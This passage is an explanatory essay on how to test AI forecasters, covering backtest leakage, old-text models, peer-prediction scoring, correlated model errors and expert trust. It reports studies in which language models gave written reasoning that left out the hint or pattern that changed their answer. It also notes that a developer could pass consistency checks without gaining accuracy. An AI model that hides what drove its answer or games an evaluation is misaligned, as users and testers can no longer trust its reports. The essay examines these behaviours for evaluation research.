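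Removing the penalty for contradictions left many more contradictions but made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.70). Without the reasoning, the forecasts were nearly as consistent, but most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. That gain therefore seems to come from training on outcomes and from the evidence in GPT-5.1's reasoning, while the penalty mostly made the forecasts more consistent.

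A tester who judged these six methods only by their contradictions would rank them badly. The method that made the forecasts worse would tie for first, while the most accurate would come fifth on sums and last on order. Andrews and Sarkar, and Paleka and colleagues, found their correlations in models that, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, nobody had trained to pass these checks. A developer could now get a clean score by adding a final step that reconciles the answers. A tester could look for contradictions the developer hadn't prepared for, since the adjusted GPT-4o-mini improved only on the checks it was adjusted for. But a forecaster that passed those checks as well might still be wrong about the duty.

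## Can a forecaster be tested on events that have already happened?

The workshop owner would like to see some actual outcomes before Friday, and the past has plenty. If she could put the chatbot back in March 2025 and ask it about the duties that governments were considering then, she could score its answers this afternoon. This is a backtest, a test in which a forecaster predicts past events as if it stood before them. It has five steps:

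1. Choose a past date, such as 1 March 2025.
2. Choose a model whose training data end before that date.
3. Give it only documents that people could have read by then, such as news reports about the proposed duties.
4. Ask for probabilities, for example that a duty on imported glass will be in force by 1 June 2025.
5. Look up the outcomes and score the forecasts at once.

In the earlier example, it took 784 questions to detect a realistic difference of 0.02 between two forecasters' Brier scores (lower is better). A backtest can supply that many results in a day, but it works only if the forecaster receives no information from after the chosen date. Any route by which such information reaches the forecaster is called leakage.

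A little leakage can spoil the result. If a forecaster knows the answers to 8% of the questions and answers 50% to the rest, its average score improves from 0.25 to 0.23, a plausible lead that could be mistaken for skill. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the leak affects those too and the false lead only looks more certain.

### Outcomes in the training data

The most obvious leak occurs when the model has already read about the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains how this happens with share prices. The training data may contain both the news that a company has received a loan and later articles about how sharply its shares rose. If a tester shows the model the loan news and asks what the shares will do next, the model may recall the rise instead of forecasting it.

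*DatedGPT* (2026) measures this effect with twelve small language models, each trained from scratch on text up to a different yearly cutoff between 2013 and 2024. The models predicted share returns from 61,000 news headlines. When a model's training data covered the period it was predicting, each standard deviation of its predictions corresponded to an extra 0.264 percentage points of return, more than chance would plausibly explain.

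Testers usually try to avoid leaked answers by asking only about events after the model's stated cutoff. But companies publish that date to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, and they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing newer. Paleka and colleagues note that the date may apply only to the main body of training text, and that the human feedback used to improve the model afterwards can be more recent. The instructions placed ahead of a user's question can also reveal later events. Anthropic's Claude app had a cutoff of November 2024, but its instructions reportedly included who had become president in January 2025.

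Tiwari and colleagues left at least 31 days between each model's cutoff and the date of the forecast, but they acknowledge that this gap can't prove the training data lacked the outcomes. The model's release date is a safer cutoff, as long as nobody changes the model or its instructions afterwards.

### Search results from the future

Many forecasters search the web, so a tester also has to restrict what the forecaster can find, usually with a search engine's date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this safeguard on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. They used Google's date filter to search for pages from before each question opened, and a language model checked about 39,000 results for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the cutoff, and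 for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

One of the questions, which opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches until 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that didn't reveal the answer itself, but the page also listed related stories, and one mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages display the wrong date for their last update. A page can also leak information by leaving something out. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 mentions no war, so a model can infer that none had started by 2024.

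To measure how much leaked information changes a forecaster's score, El Lahib and colleagues gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 93 questions from 2025. With only clean pages it scored 0.242 (lower is better), about the same as with no pages at all. With only the pages that contained strong evidence or the answer itself, it scored 0.108. This difference is close to a worst case, because they chose questions for which at least one page gave the answer. The same model also judged which pages leaked, and it agreed with human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 134.

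Tao and colleagues found a similar problem with search services built for AI systems. They recorded search results while prediction-market questions were still open. After 60 of these questions had settled, they repeated the searches with date filters and asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to forecast from each set of results.

| Search results | Questions whose outcome they all but stated | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
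| Recorded while the questions were open (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter (Serper) | 43% | 0.194 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter (Tavily) | 60% | 0.137 |
| Searched afterwards with a date filter (Exa) | 92% | 0.080 |

Most of the 10% in the first row is false alarms and outcomes that were already public, so the other percentages are probably somewhat too high as well. The difference in Brier score between the first two rows could be chance, but the other two differences are much too large for that. Exa's filter removed every page whose recorded date was too recent, but Exa had no date for 61% of its results, and the filter let those through.

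An old page that nobody has edited can still leak information about later events, because today's search engine determines whether it appears in the results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics. Few people would have connected that date with politics before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021.

Deleting every page that contains later information creates another bias. A deleted page may have carried a report that suggested the wrong outcome before its owner updated it. A forecaster at the time would have had to deal with that report, so a backtest without it is too easy.

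### Questions that give away their answers

Paleka and colleagues describe a problem they call logical leakage, which can occur even if neither the model nor its documents contain information from after the forecast date. In their example, a time traveller from 2035 asks you whether people will find alien life before 2040 and wants to grade your answer. You can infer that the answer is yes, because if nobody had found any by 2035, the traveller couldn't yet know the answer.

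One example is whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, a question someone might have asked in 2021. She died in 2022, so a tester in 2025 could include the question in a backtest. But she would have turned 100 in April 2026, so the only answer anyone could have known in 2025 was no. A model that knew the date of the test could answer correctly without knowing anything about her health. The question became fair in April 2026, when the answer would have been known whether or not she had lived.

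Logical leakage can also make an honest forecaster look bad. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects questions about whether events will happen before 2036, and scores those that have already resolved. All of them resolved yes, because a question can't resolve no until 2036. A forecaster who correctly gave each event a 30% chance gets a Brier score of 0.49 on these questions, while one who says 100% to everything gets a perfect 0.

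Paleka and colleagues found this fault in at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset that Halawi and others published in 2024, and in at least 10% of the questions in another dataset. They propose keeping a question only if the tester would know the outcome by now whichever way it had gone.

Questions that a program writes from old news articles have a related fault, since journalists mostly report things that happened. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question suggests its own answer. In the dataset it came from, simple classifiers got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right by using shortcuts like this. The method also misses questions that a forecaster might well have faced beforehand. If a company closes early in the year, for example,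 a program working from later news is unlikely to write a question about its autumn revenue.

A backtest from a single date can also reward one lucky guess many times. Suppose a tester asks a hundred systems to forecast American policy in 2025 as if it were still September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who won the presidential election in between. A system that treated the right winner as certain will beat one that sensibly allowed for both. Paleka and his co-authors recommend running several backtests from different dates, so that no single event decides them all.

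### The dating of Daniel 11

Critics of prophecy recognised this kind of fault long before computers. Daniel 11, set in the sixth century BCE under Persian rule, foretells a mighty Greek king whose empire will split into four, followed by generations of war between a "king of the north" and a "king of the south". This closely fits Alexander the Great and the dynasties that ruled Syria and Egypt after him, including a failed marriage alliance. The most detailed part fits Antiochus IV, the Syrian king who stopped the sacrifices in the Jerusalem temple and desecrated it in 167 BCE.

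In the third century CE, the philosopher Porphyry argued that someone living in Judaea under Antiochus had written the Book of Daniel. Porphyry's work is lost, but the Christian scholar Jerome summarised the argument in order to refute it. According to Jerome, Porphyry held that the book's author had written true history up to Antiochus, and that any guesses about later events were false because the author didn't know the future. Scholars call such a text a *vaticinium ex eventu*, a prophecy written after the event.

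Most modern scholars agree, and they put the break at verse 40. From there, the northern king overruns Egypt again and dies while camped between the sea and the holy mountain. Porphyry seems to have believed that this last Egyptian war took place, but historians have found no good evidence of it, and Antiochus died in Persia in 164 BCE. The scholars conclude that the author wrote after the desecration in 167 but before he heard of the king's death. Jerome defended the traditional view, which many believers still hold, that the prophecy is genuine and Daniel received it in the sixth century BCE.

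The dating doesn't depend entirely on Porphyry's assumption that nobody can foresee the future. If the author was describing his own past, his accuracy had to end at about the time he was writing. If he could see centuries ahead, it would be a strange coincidence for his accuracy to end within three years of the events he described in most detail.

### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

Testers use a similar method to find out where a model's training data end. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a language model trained on English text from before 1931. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable each one was to the model:

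surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

Small differences on this scale matter. If the surprise of a 100-byte description rises from 1.0 to 1.2, the model assigns it a probability about a million times lower (2²⁰). For talkie, surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rises in three models trained on old text. Surprise stayed roughly flat for a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose training data probably covered nearly all of the events.

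The edge of a model's knowledge is less sharp than the break in Daniel 11. Training data contain less about events just before the cutoff, because people keep writing about an event for years afterward. In tests by Luo and colleagues, surprise started to rise shortly before the cutoff.

Surprise can also rise for reasons other than the end of the training data. Even a forecaster with no memory of the outcomes gets worse as the events get further away, and language changes too. Text about the internet would be improbable to talkie no matter how well the model could predict history. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday activities in the prose of the 1800s, their own model's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%. A sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff therefore suggests memory much more strongly than a gradual decline does.

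A drop in accuracy at the cutoff also doesn't show that no later text leaked into the training data. Scholars can check the closing verses of Daniel 11 one by one, but an average over thousands of events will hardly change if 1% of them have leaked. Although talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, its answers correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws from his New Deal. They also gave 1937 as the end of his presidency, though he served until 1945. By Porphyry's reasoning, the leaked text may date from Roosevelt's first term, but talkie's answers also included some details of the Second World War.

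### Replaying recorded evidence

Since date filters are unreliable, some researchers have replaced the live web with a fixed record. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) used an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Nine open models, all older than the test period, answered 216 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, once from memory and once after searching the archive. For each question, the search returned only what people had written before a cutoff, which was no later than the day before the market closed.

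Searching a Reddit archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B improved by the largest percentage, 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. The ninth model's score worsened from 0.256 to 0.318. Searching helped on sports and awards questions, where Reddit users had discussed relevant facts beforehand. It hurt most on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and models without the archive usually predicted that the song wouldn't. Models that searched the archive found posts by excited fans and treated their excitement as evidence that it would.

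The archive doesn't appear to leak outcomes, but the outcomes influenced which questions were chosen. Ye and colleagues wanted events that Reddit had discussed in advance, so they used a model with access to each outcome to rate how strongly the archive supported it, and kept only questions with a strong rating. This tends to exclude questions on which Reddit was misleading, so searching the archive probably helps less on questions that haven't been filtered this way. They also balanced the questions so that about half resolved yes, whereas 83% of the original markets had resolved no.

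In ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues avoid both problems by choosing the questions and recording the evidence before anyone knows the outcomes. Every two days, their program searches four services for evidence on each open question and stores the results. Once the questions have settled, a model reads the stored results in order and makes a forecast at each stage, as if it were following the news. The program hides the market price and any result dated later than that stage.

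Because every model can read the same evidence, a tester can change one part of the forecaster at a time. Switching the search service changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst of four models differed by only 0.027. When the models did much worse than the market, it was mainly because they hadn't found information that was already public. According to the model that diagnosed these errors, this accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading what they had found.

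However, nobody can go back and record searches they didn't make at the time. The first release has only 150 questions, which all closed within about two weeks. It will also go out of date, because later models may learn the outcomes in training, and the stored evidence will then no longer test them fairly. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came out after the questions had resolved, but it scored 0.266 without any evidence, so it showed no sign of having learned the outcomes.

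### Models trained only on old text

Using stored evidence doesn't change what a model remembers. The thorough solution is to train a model only on text from before a certain date, as with talkie and *DatedGPT*. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on English text from 1700 to 1913. Companies normally use examples from modern people or AI systems to teach a model to hold a conversation, and these examples can introduce later knowledge. Luo and colleagues therefore built the model's example answers only from words in the old documents, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this".

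They then asked several models about 1,744 historical events. The lower figure in each range counts answers with the right year and correct details, and the higher one counts answers with correct details whatever the year.

| Model | Last year of training text | Recalled events before the cutoff | Recalled events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0–0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
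| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6–13.5% | 0–0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0–0.5% | 0% |

TimeCapsuleLLM's perfect score in the last column is weak evidence against a leak, because the model can reproduce hardly any facts, leaked or not. The more capable models did show slight leaks. TypewriterLM had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to library records that date a journal by the year its first volume appeared, which let later volumes of old journals pass the filter.

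These models could be tested over horizons too long for a live test. A tester could ask talkie about 1960, thirty years after its cutoff, and score the answers today. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasts get worse at longer horizons. But a tester choosing questions in 2026 would find it hard to ask about the 1930s without hinting at what became important. Old text is also scarce, so the models are weak. On a test of everyday common sense, talkie did about as well as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model roughly an eighth its size.

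### What a clean backtest covers

If the workshop owner finds a backtest with no leakage and the chatbot does very well in it, she has good evidence of its skill on the kinds of past questions that people asked and recorded. Those may not be much like hers. In the first release of ForecastGym, 109 of the 150 questions were about sports and culture. Paleka and colleagues show that about half of an early set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from one database of armed conflicts. She should look for the chatbot's results on trade policy questions, even if there are only a few dozen.

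A clean backtest also can't test forecasts that reach further ahead than the time since the model's training data ended. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a stated cutoff of March 2026, so in October 2026 it can be tested on forecasts up to about seven months ahead. That is enough for her question about the duty on 1 March, but for a question about 2056 she would need a model whose training data ended thirty years ago. Any skill that model showed wouldn't be evidence that her chatbot has the same skill.

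## Can agreement or good reasons stand in for the outcome?

On Thursday the workshop owner asks a second company's chatbot about the plywood duty. It also answers 90%, and both chatbots give sensible reasons, such as the minister's recent speeches and the government's need for revenue. She got the agreement and the reasons without having to wait, and she could get both just as quickly for a question about 2056, which no backtest of a current model can cover.

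### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Nobody can pay a forecaster today for being right about 2056. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying for agreement with other forecasters instead, which an organizer can check immediately. The organizer picks people with good track records, splits them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close her forecast comes to the other team's median. If she believes the other team is skilled and trying hard, her best guess at its median is her own best guess at the truth.

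An experiment in June 2021 tested whether rewarding people for predicting a panel's forecasts works as well as rewarding them for predicting the outcomes, using questions that would resolve soon. In an online survey, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The experimenters randomly assigned them to three groups. One group could win prizes for coming closest to the outcomes, another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. On a scale where lower is better and the lottery group's average error is 0, the median scores were −0.53 for people predicting the outcomes, −0.52 for people predicting the panel, and −0.34 for the lottery group. Predicting the panel worked about as well as predicting the outcomes by this measure, which used the midpoint of each forecast. When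 the experimenters scored the whole range of each forecast instead, the people predicting outcomes did somewhat better (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03).

However, the superforecasters' own prizes depended on the outcomes, so the people predicting the panel's forecasts were predicting a group with a direct reason to be right. A panel forecasting 2056 would have no such reason, so the experiment doesn't test the situation the method was designed for.

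A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 with no new policy and under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Nobody can observe the effect of a policy that the government didn't adopt, so Karger and colleagues scored each forecaster against the other team. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

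The forecasts that assumed no new policy could be roughly compared with the real death toll. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and just under 379,000 people died, which was still within the range the forecasters thought plausible. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but nearly three times that many people had died that year by the end of September. Two teams can evidently agree on which policies would help most even when their combined forecast of deaths is far too low.

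### Agreeing on the easy answer

Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters for agreeing on an answer that took no effort. Its inventors illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If Anna and Bob are going to say 0, Charlie loses the prize by saying anything else, however much work he has done. The same applies if the other two are going to say 100 million or 500 million, so all three answers are stable.

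The proposed remedy is to include someone who always does careful research. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna will do it, and believe that careful research leads everyone to the same number, they have to do it too to match her. A good track record helps an organizer find someone like Anna, but that record will come from short-range questions.

Forecasters also have a reason to leave out a fact that the other team probably lacks. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. After the Covid-19 study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs. On average, they put the difference at 15%.

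In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call such scores a "silver standard". They suggest pairing each long-range question with a prediction of the other team's answer, so that people get feedback within days on their forecasts for 25 years ahead. They would trust the scores only where these have been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to help predict things that people can check. That condition is sensible, but nobody can yet check whether the scores predict the accuracy of the 25-year forecasts.

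### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, published another method for questions without a checkable answer, called Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Someone who chooses answer *k* scores

ln(*x*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + *α* Σⱼ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of people who chose *k*, and *g*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The second term, which the organizer weights by *α*, scores her predictions, *y*ⱼ, against the actual shares. It is zero if she predicted them exactly and negative otherwise.

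Suppose an organizer asks 1,000 forecasters whether AI systems will make most first diagnoses in 2056. Everyone predicts that 75% will say yes, but only 60% do. The first term scores a yes answer at ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, and a no answer at ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. If *α* is 1, everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction.

This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is no will expect "no" to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so she expects her honest answer to score best. Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy in a large group if everyone else is honest and all started from the same assumptions. According to Karger and colleagues, a 2017 study found that the method also made people more honest in online surveys. But an honest answer can still be wrong, and the formula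 doesn't take into account what happens in 2056.

The group can also coordinate on an answer that contains no information. Suppose all 1,000 people say yes regardless of what they believe, and predict that 99% of the group will say yes. Each scores about 0. A lone dissenter who says no scores ln(0.001/0.01), or −2.3, on the first term, because "no" is ten times rarer than the group predicted, so nobody gains by changing his answer. With *α* below 1, an honest group would score slightly better on average, but its members would have to do the research.

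People would normally have to communicate or have an obvious answer to settle on to coordinate like this. Two AI systems might do it without communicating if their training has given them the same default answer.

### How many opinions are ten models worth?

Suppose *n* forecasters have errors with the same variance, *σ*², and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*. The error of their average forecast has a variance of

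[*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*²] / *n*² = *σ*² [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

When errors are independent, *r* is 0 and averaging ten forecasts divides the variance by ten. When *r* is 0.8, averaging multiplies the variance by 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82, so ten forecasters reduce it only as much as 1/0.82, or about 1.2, independent ones would. The table gives the equivalent number of independent forecasters for other cases.

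| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | Unlimited forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between AI forecasters. It concludes that three models are worth about 1.3 independent ones, although the formula above gives 1.2.

The correlation between models' forecasting errors can overstate how much the models have in common. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 70% chance, both will be 30 points too low if it happens and 70 points too high if it doesn't. Their errors match even though neither has made a mistake. A high correlation means that averaging the forecasts won't improve the score much, but part of the correlation may come from chance in the events themselves.

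Exam questions avoid this problem because their answers are already known. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies.

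Errors in the answer key may partly explain the result for accurate models. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will agree on the correct answer and the tester will count it as a shared error. But such errors are unlikely to explain most of the agreement across thousands of questions and hundreds of models, many of them weak.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. If the workshop owner asks the second chatbot whether the first one's forecast looks right, it may likewise approve an error that it would have made too.

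Taking a vote among models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The comparison with the best model is slightly unfair to voting, since somebody without the answers wouldn't have known which model was best.

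Conventional statistical models have the same problem. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculates that averaging 28 models that forecast Covid-19 in the United States would have reduced the error by 97% if the models had been unbiased and independent. The actual reduction was 34%. The 97% looks too high, because the typical size of an averaged error shrinks with the square root of the number of models, which gives a reduction of about 80%. Even by that lower figure, averaging achieved less than half of the possible reduction.

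Combining forecasts can still help if the forecasters differ. On 113 Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the best combinations used accurate models that made different errors. For the workshop owner, a chatbot that has searched customs notices might add more than a third that has read the same news as the first two.

### The novice and the two experts

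Suppose the second chatbot had said 30% instead of 90%. The workshop owner would then face a problem that the philosopher Alvin Goldman described. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other when she doesn't know enough to judge the subject herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might have:

1. The arguments each expert gives.
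2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including credentials such as degrees.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Arguments are hard for a novice to judge because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't tell whether they are true. She also can't tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion. The workshop owner can look up whether the minister gave a speech about plywood, but she doesn't know how often such speeches lead to duties.

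Goldman thinks a layperson can learn something from a debate between two experts. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He also considers how quickly and smoothly each expert replies, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly about almost everything, so doing so is almost no evidence of what they know.

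A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A novice who has heard the guru gets no further evidence from a thousand followers, even though each is exactly as reliable as he is. Suppose a chatbot makes a prediction, and a second chatbot would confirm it 95% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19, so the confirmation raises a 70% belief to only about 73%.

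*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them, and GPT-4.1 and the Claude models tended to be confident in the wrong answers they shared. The study warns that agreement between models from different companies is not in itself evidence of correctness. By Goldman's reasoning, this warning is slightly too strong, because shared errors weaken the evidence from agreement but eliminate it only if the models are just as likely to agree when they are wrong as when they are right. Keeping the models apart, as Sennacherib did with his diviners, won't remove errors they learned from the same text.

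The closest thing a chatbot has to a degree is its result on a public benchmark. Goldman says we can often extend trust from proven experts to the people they train, since the trainees probably learn the same methods. But a new model may not inherit the abilities of the one it replaces. A law exam also measures a model's knowledge of existing law, which is only part of what is needed to predict a new duty.

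Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Of the reports with non-profit funding, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A chatbot has no financial stake in its forecasts, but its maker has an interest in appearing accurate, so a user should give more weight to an independent test than to figures in an advertisement. Goldman worries even more about a bias that affects a whole field, because an outsider will see experts agreeing and have no easy way to find out why. AI companies may create a similar problem by training their models on much of the same text.

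### How an outsider can check an expert

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best of the five sources. But if the novice can't judge claims in the expert's field, how could she know that the expert's earlier claims were right?

His answer is that a claim can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether it was true, but on the day, anybody standing in the street in Santa Fe will know. The outsider needs no astronomy to check the prediction and only has to remember that the astronomer made it in advance. If the astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, the outsider can infer that the astronomer has some way of knowing these things that she lacks, even if she doesn't understand what it is.

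This is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers. Goldman points out that a doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, so a cure is unlikely to be a lucky guess. A yes-or-no forecast is much more likely to be right by luck. If the workshop owner asked for the exact date and rate of the duty, one correct answer would be stronger evidence than several correct answers about whether there will be a duty.

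People who read Goldman's paper in 2001 won't be in Santa Fe in 2130 to check whether the predicted eclipse occurs. They can trust the prediction only because astronomers have correctly predicted other eclipses. Track records support the other sources too. Goldman says that once outsiders have verified some experts, they have better grounds for trusting the people those experts train or recommend, and for giving weight to how many experts agree.

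*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, notes that Goldman and his successors ask novices to assess the experts because assessing the question directly is so unpromising. With a language model, the workshop owner can partly assess the question herself, by asking for explanations of customs law until she understands more of the argument. But then she is relying on those explanations, which may come from one of the two chatbots she was trying to judge.

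### Scoring the evidence and the reasoning

If good reasoning reliably went with good forecasts, a tester could learn to recognise good reasoning on resolved questions and then look for it on open ones. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) measures both, using 345 resolved questions and 14,141 articles. Each question has a simulated date, and a filter hides every article published on or after that date. The AI system gives a probability, lists its sources and, in some versions, draws a graph of the events it predicts will cause the outcome.

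Another AI system, which knows the outcome, then collects articles and draws its own graph of how the outcome came about. The evidence score is the share of the forecaster's sources that also appear in this later collection. The reasoning score is the share of the five most important events in the later graph that the forecaster had included, with dates off by no more than a week.

Chi and colleagues tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 120 of the questions. To limit leakage, they left out questions that had opened before a model's training cutoff. The last two columns of the table compare forecasts that turned out right with those that turned out wrong.

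| What the forecaster could do | Accuracy | Evidence score (right / wrong) | Reasoning score (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 58.7% | – | – |
| Draw a graph from memory | 56.6% | – | 5.1% / 4.7% |
| Search | 68.8% | 63.7% / 61.5% | – |
| Search and draw a graph | 64.4% | 62.6% / 48.0% | 10.8% / 8.0% |
| The same, one day before the question resolved | 74.7% | 70.1% / 64.8% | 15.0% / 12.9% |

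Searching improved accuracy by about ten points. Asking the models to graph causes as well made them less accurate than searching alone, and all six models' Brier scores got worse, though GPT-5.4's hardly changed. When models worked from memory, correct and incorrect forecasts had almost the same reasoning scores. The only large gap between correct and incorrect forecasts was in evidence scores when models both searched and graphed causes, but DeepSeek V4 Flash cited slightly better sources when it was wrong.

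That gap is also hard to interpret because the scoring system had access to the outcome when it selected the relevant articles. Suppose the underdog won a close election. A forecaster who sensibly favoured the other candidate will have cited polls that showed her ahead. Articles selected to explain the underdog's win may leave those polls out, in which case the forecaster gets a low evidence score because of bad luck rather than bad judgement.

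The later graphs also contain mistakes. Human reviewers checked 492 events, accepted 68%, and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event. Chi and colleagues therefore describe the reasoning score as a measure of agreement with hindsight, not as proof that the causes are right.

The workshop owner can't use the scores by Friday because they require the outcome. She could use what the test found about forecasters in general, but choosing the forecast with the more detailed causal story would have helped a reader little. A chatbot that had searched for recent news would be a better choice than one answering from memory.

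### Whether the reasons produced the number

Even excellent reasons may not be the ones that led to the forecast. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and wrote explanations that defended the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25% of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Companies have since replaced all these models, and none of the questions were forecasts, but the experiments show that a model can write a plausible explanation that omits what changed its answer.

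The workshop owner can try a simple version of this herself by asking about the duty in two fresh sessions and adding an irrelevant remark, like those Andrews and Sarkar used, to one of them. If the probability changes while the reasons stay the same, the reasons don't fully explain the probability.

Incomplete reasons can still contain useful information. When Yuan and colleagues revised GPT-5.1's forecasts, most of the improvement depended on the model's written reasoning. That reasoning could have included useful evidence whether or not it had produced the original forecast.

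Human readers seem to have more trouble separating the useful part of an explanation from the rest. In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to exam questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An explanation helps someone decide whether to trust an answer only if it raises their confidence more when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

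The workshop owner may therefore do better to write down both chatbots' probabilities before she reads their reasons, and then check the claims in those reasons. If one chatbot cites a speech that the minister never gave, she has found a fault before Friday. If the speech is genuine, she still has to work out how much it should change the odds, and Chi and colleagues found that the models often had trouble with that step.

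## Does accuracy in the short run justify trust in the long run?

The workshop owner's bank offers her a 25-year loan for a bigger workshop. Before signing, she asks the chatbot how likely it is that automated factories will have put most small furniture makers out of business by 2051, and it answers 30%. Suppose she has scored hundreds of its forecasts, all about events a few months ahead, and it has done very well. She wants to infer that the 30% is a good forecast too.

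Her inference assumes that forecasting 25 years ahead takes the same skill as forecasting three months ahead, and that the same causes matter over both periods. Whether a duty is in force by 1 March depends mostly on one minister's plans and a parliamentary timetable, so a forecaster who follows the news closely has an advantage. By 2051 that minister will probably have retired, and the fate of small workshops will depend on wages, the price of machines and future inventions.

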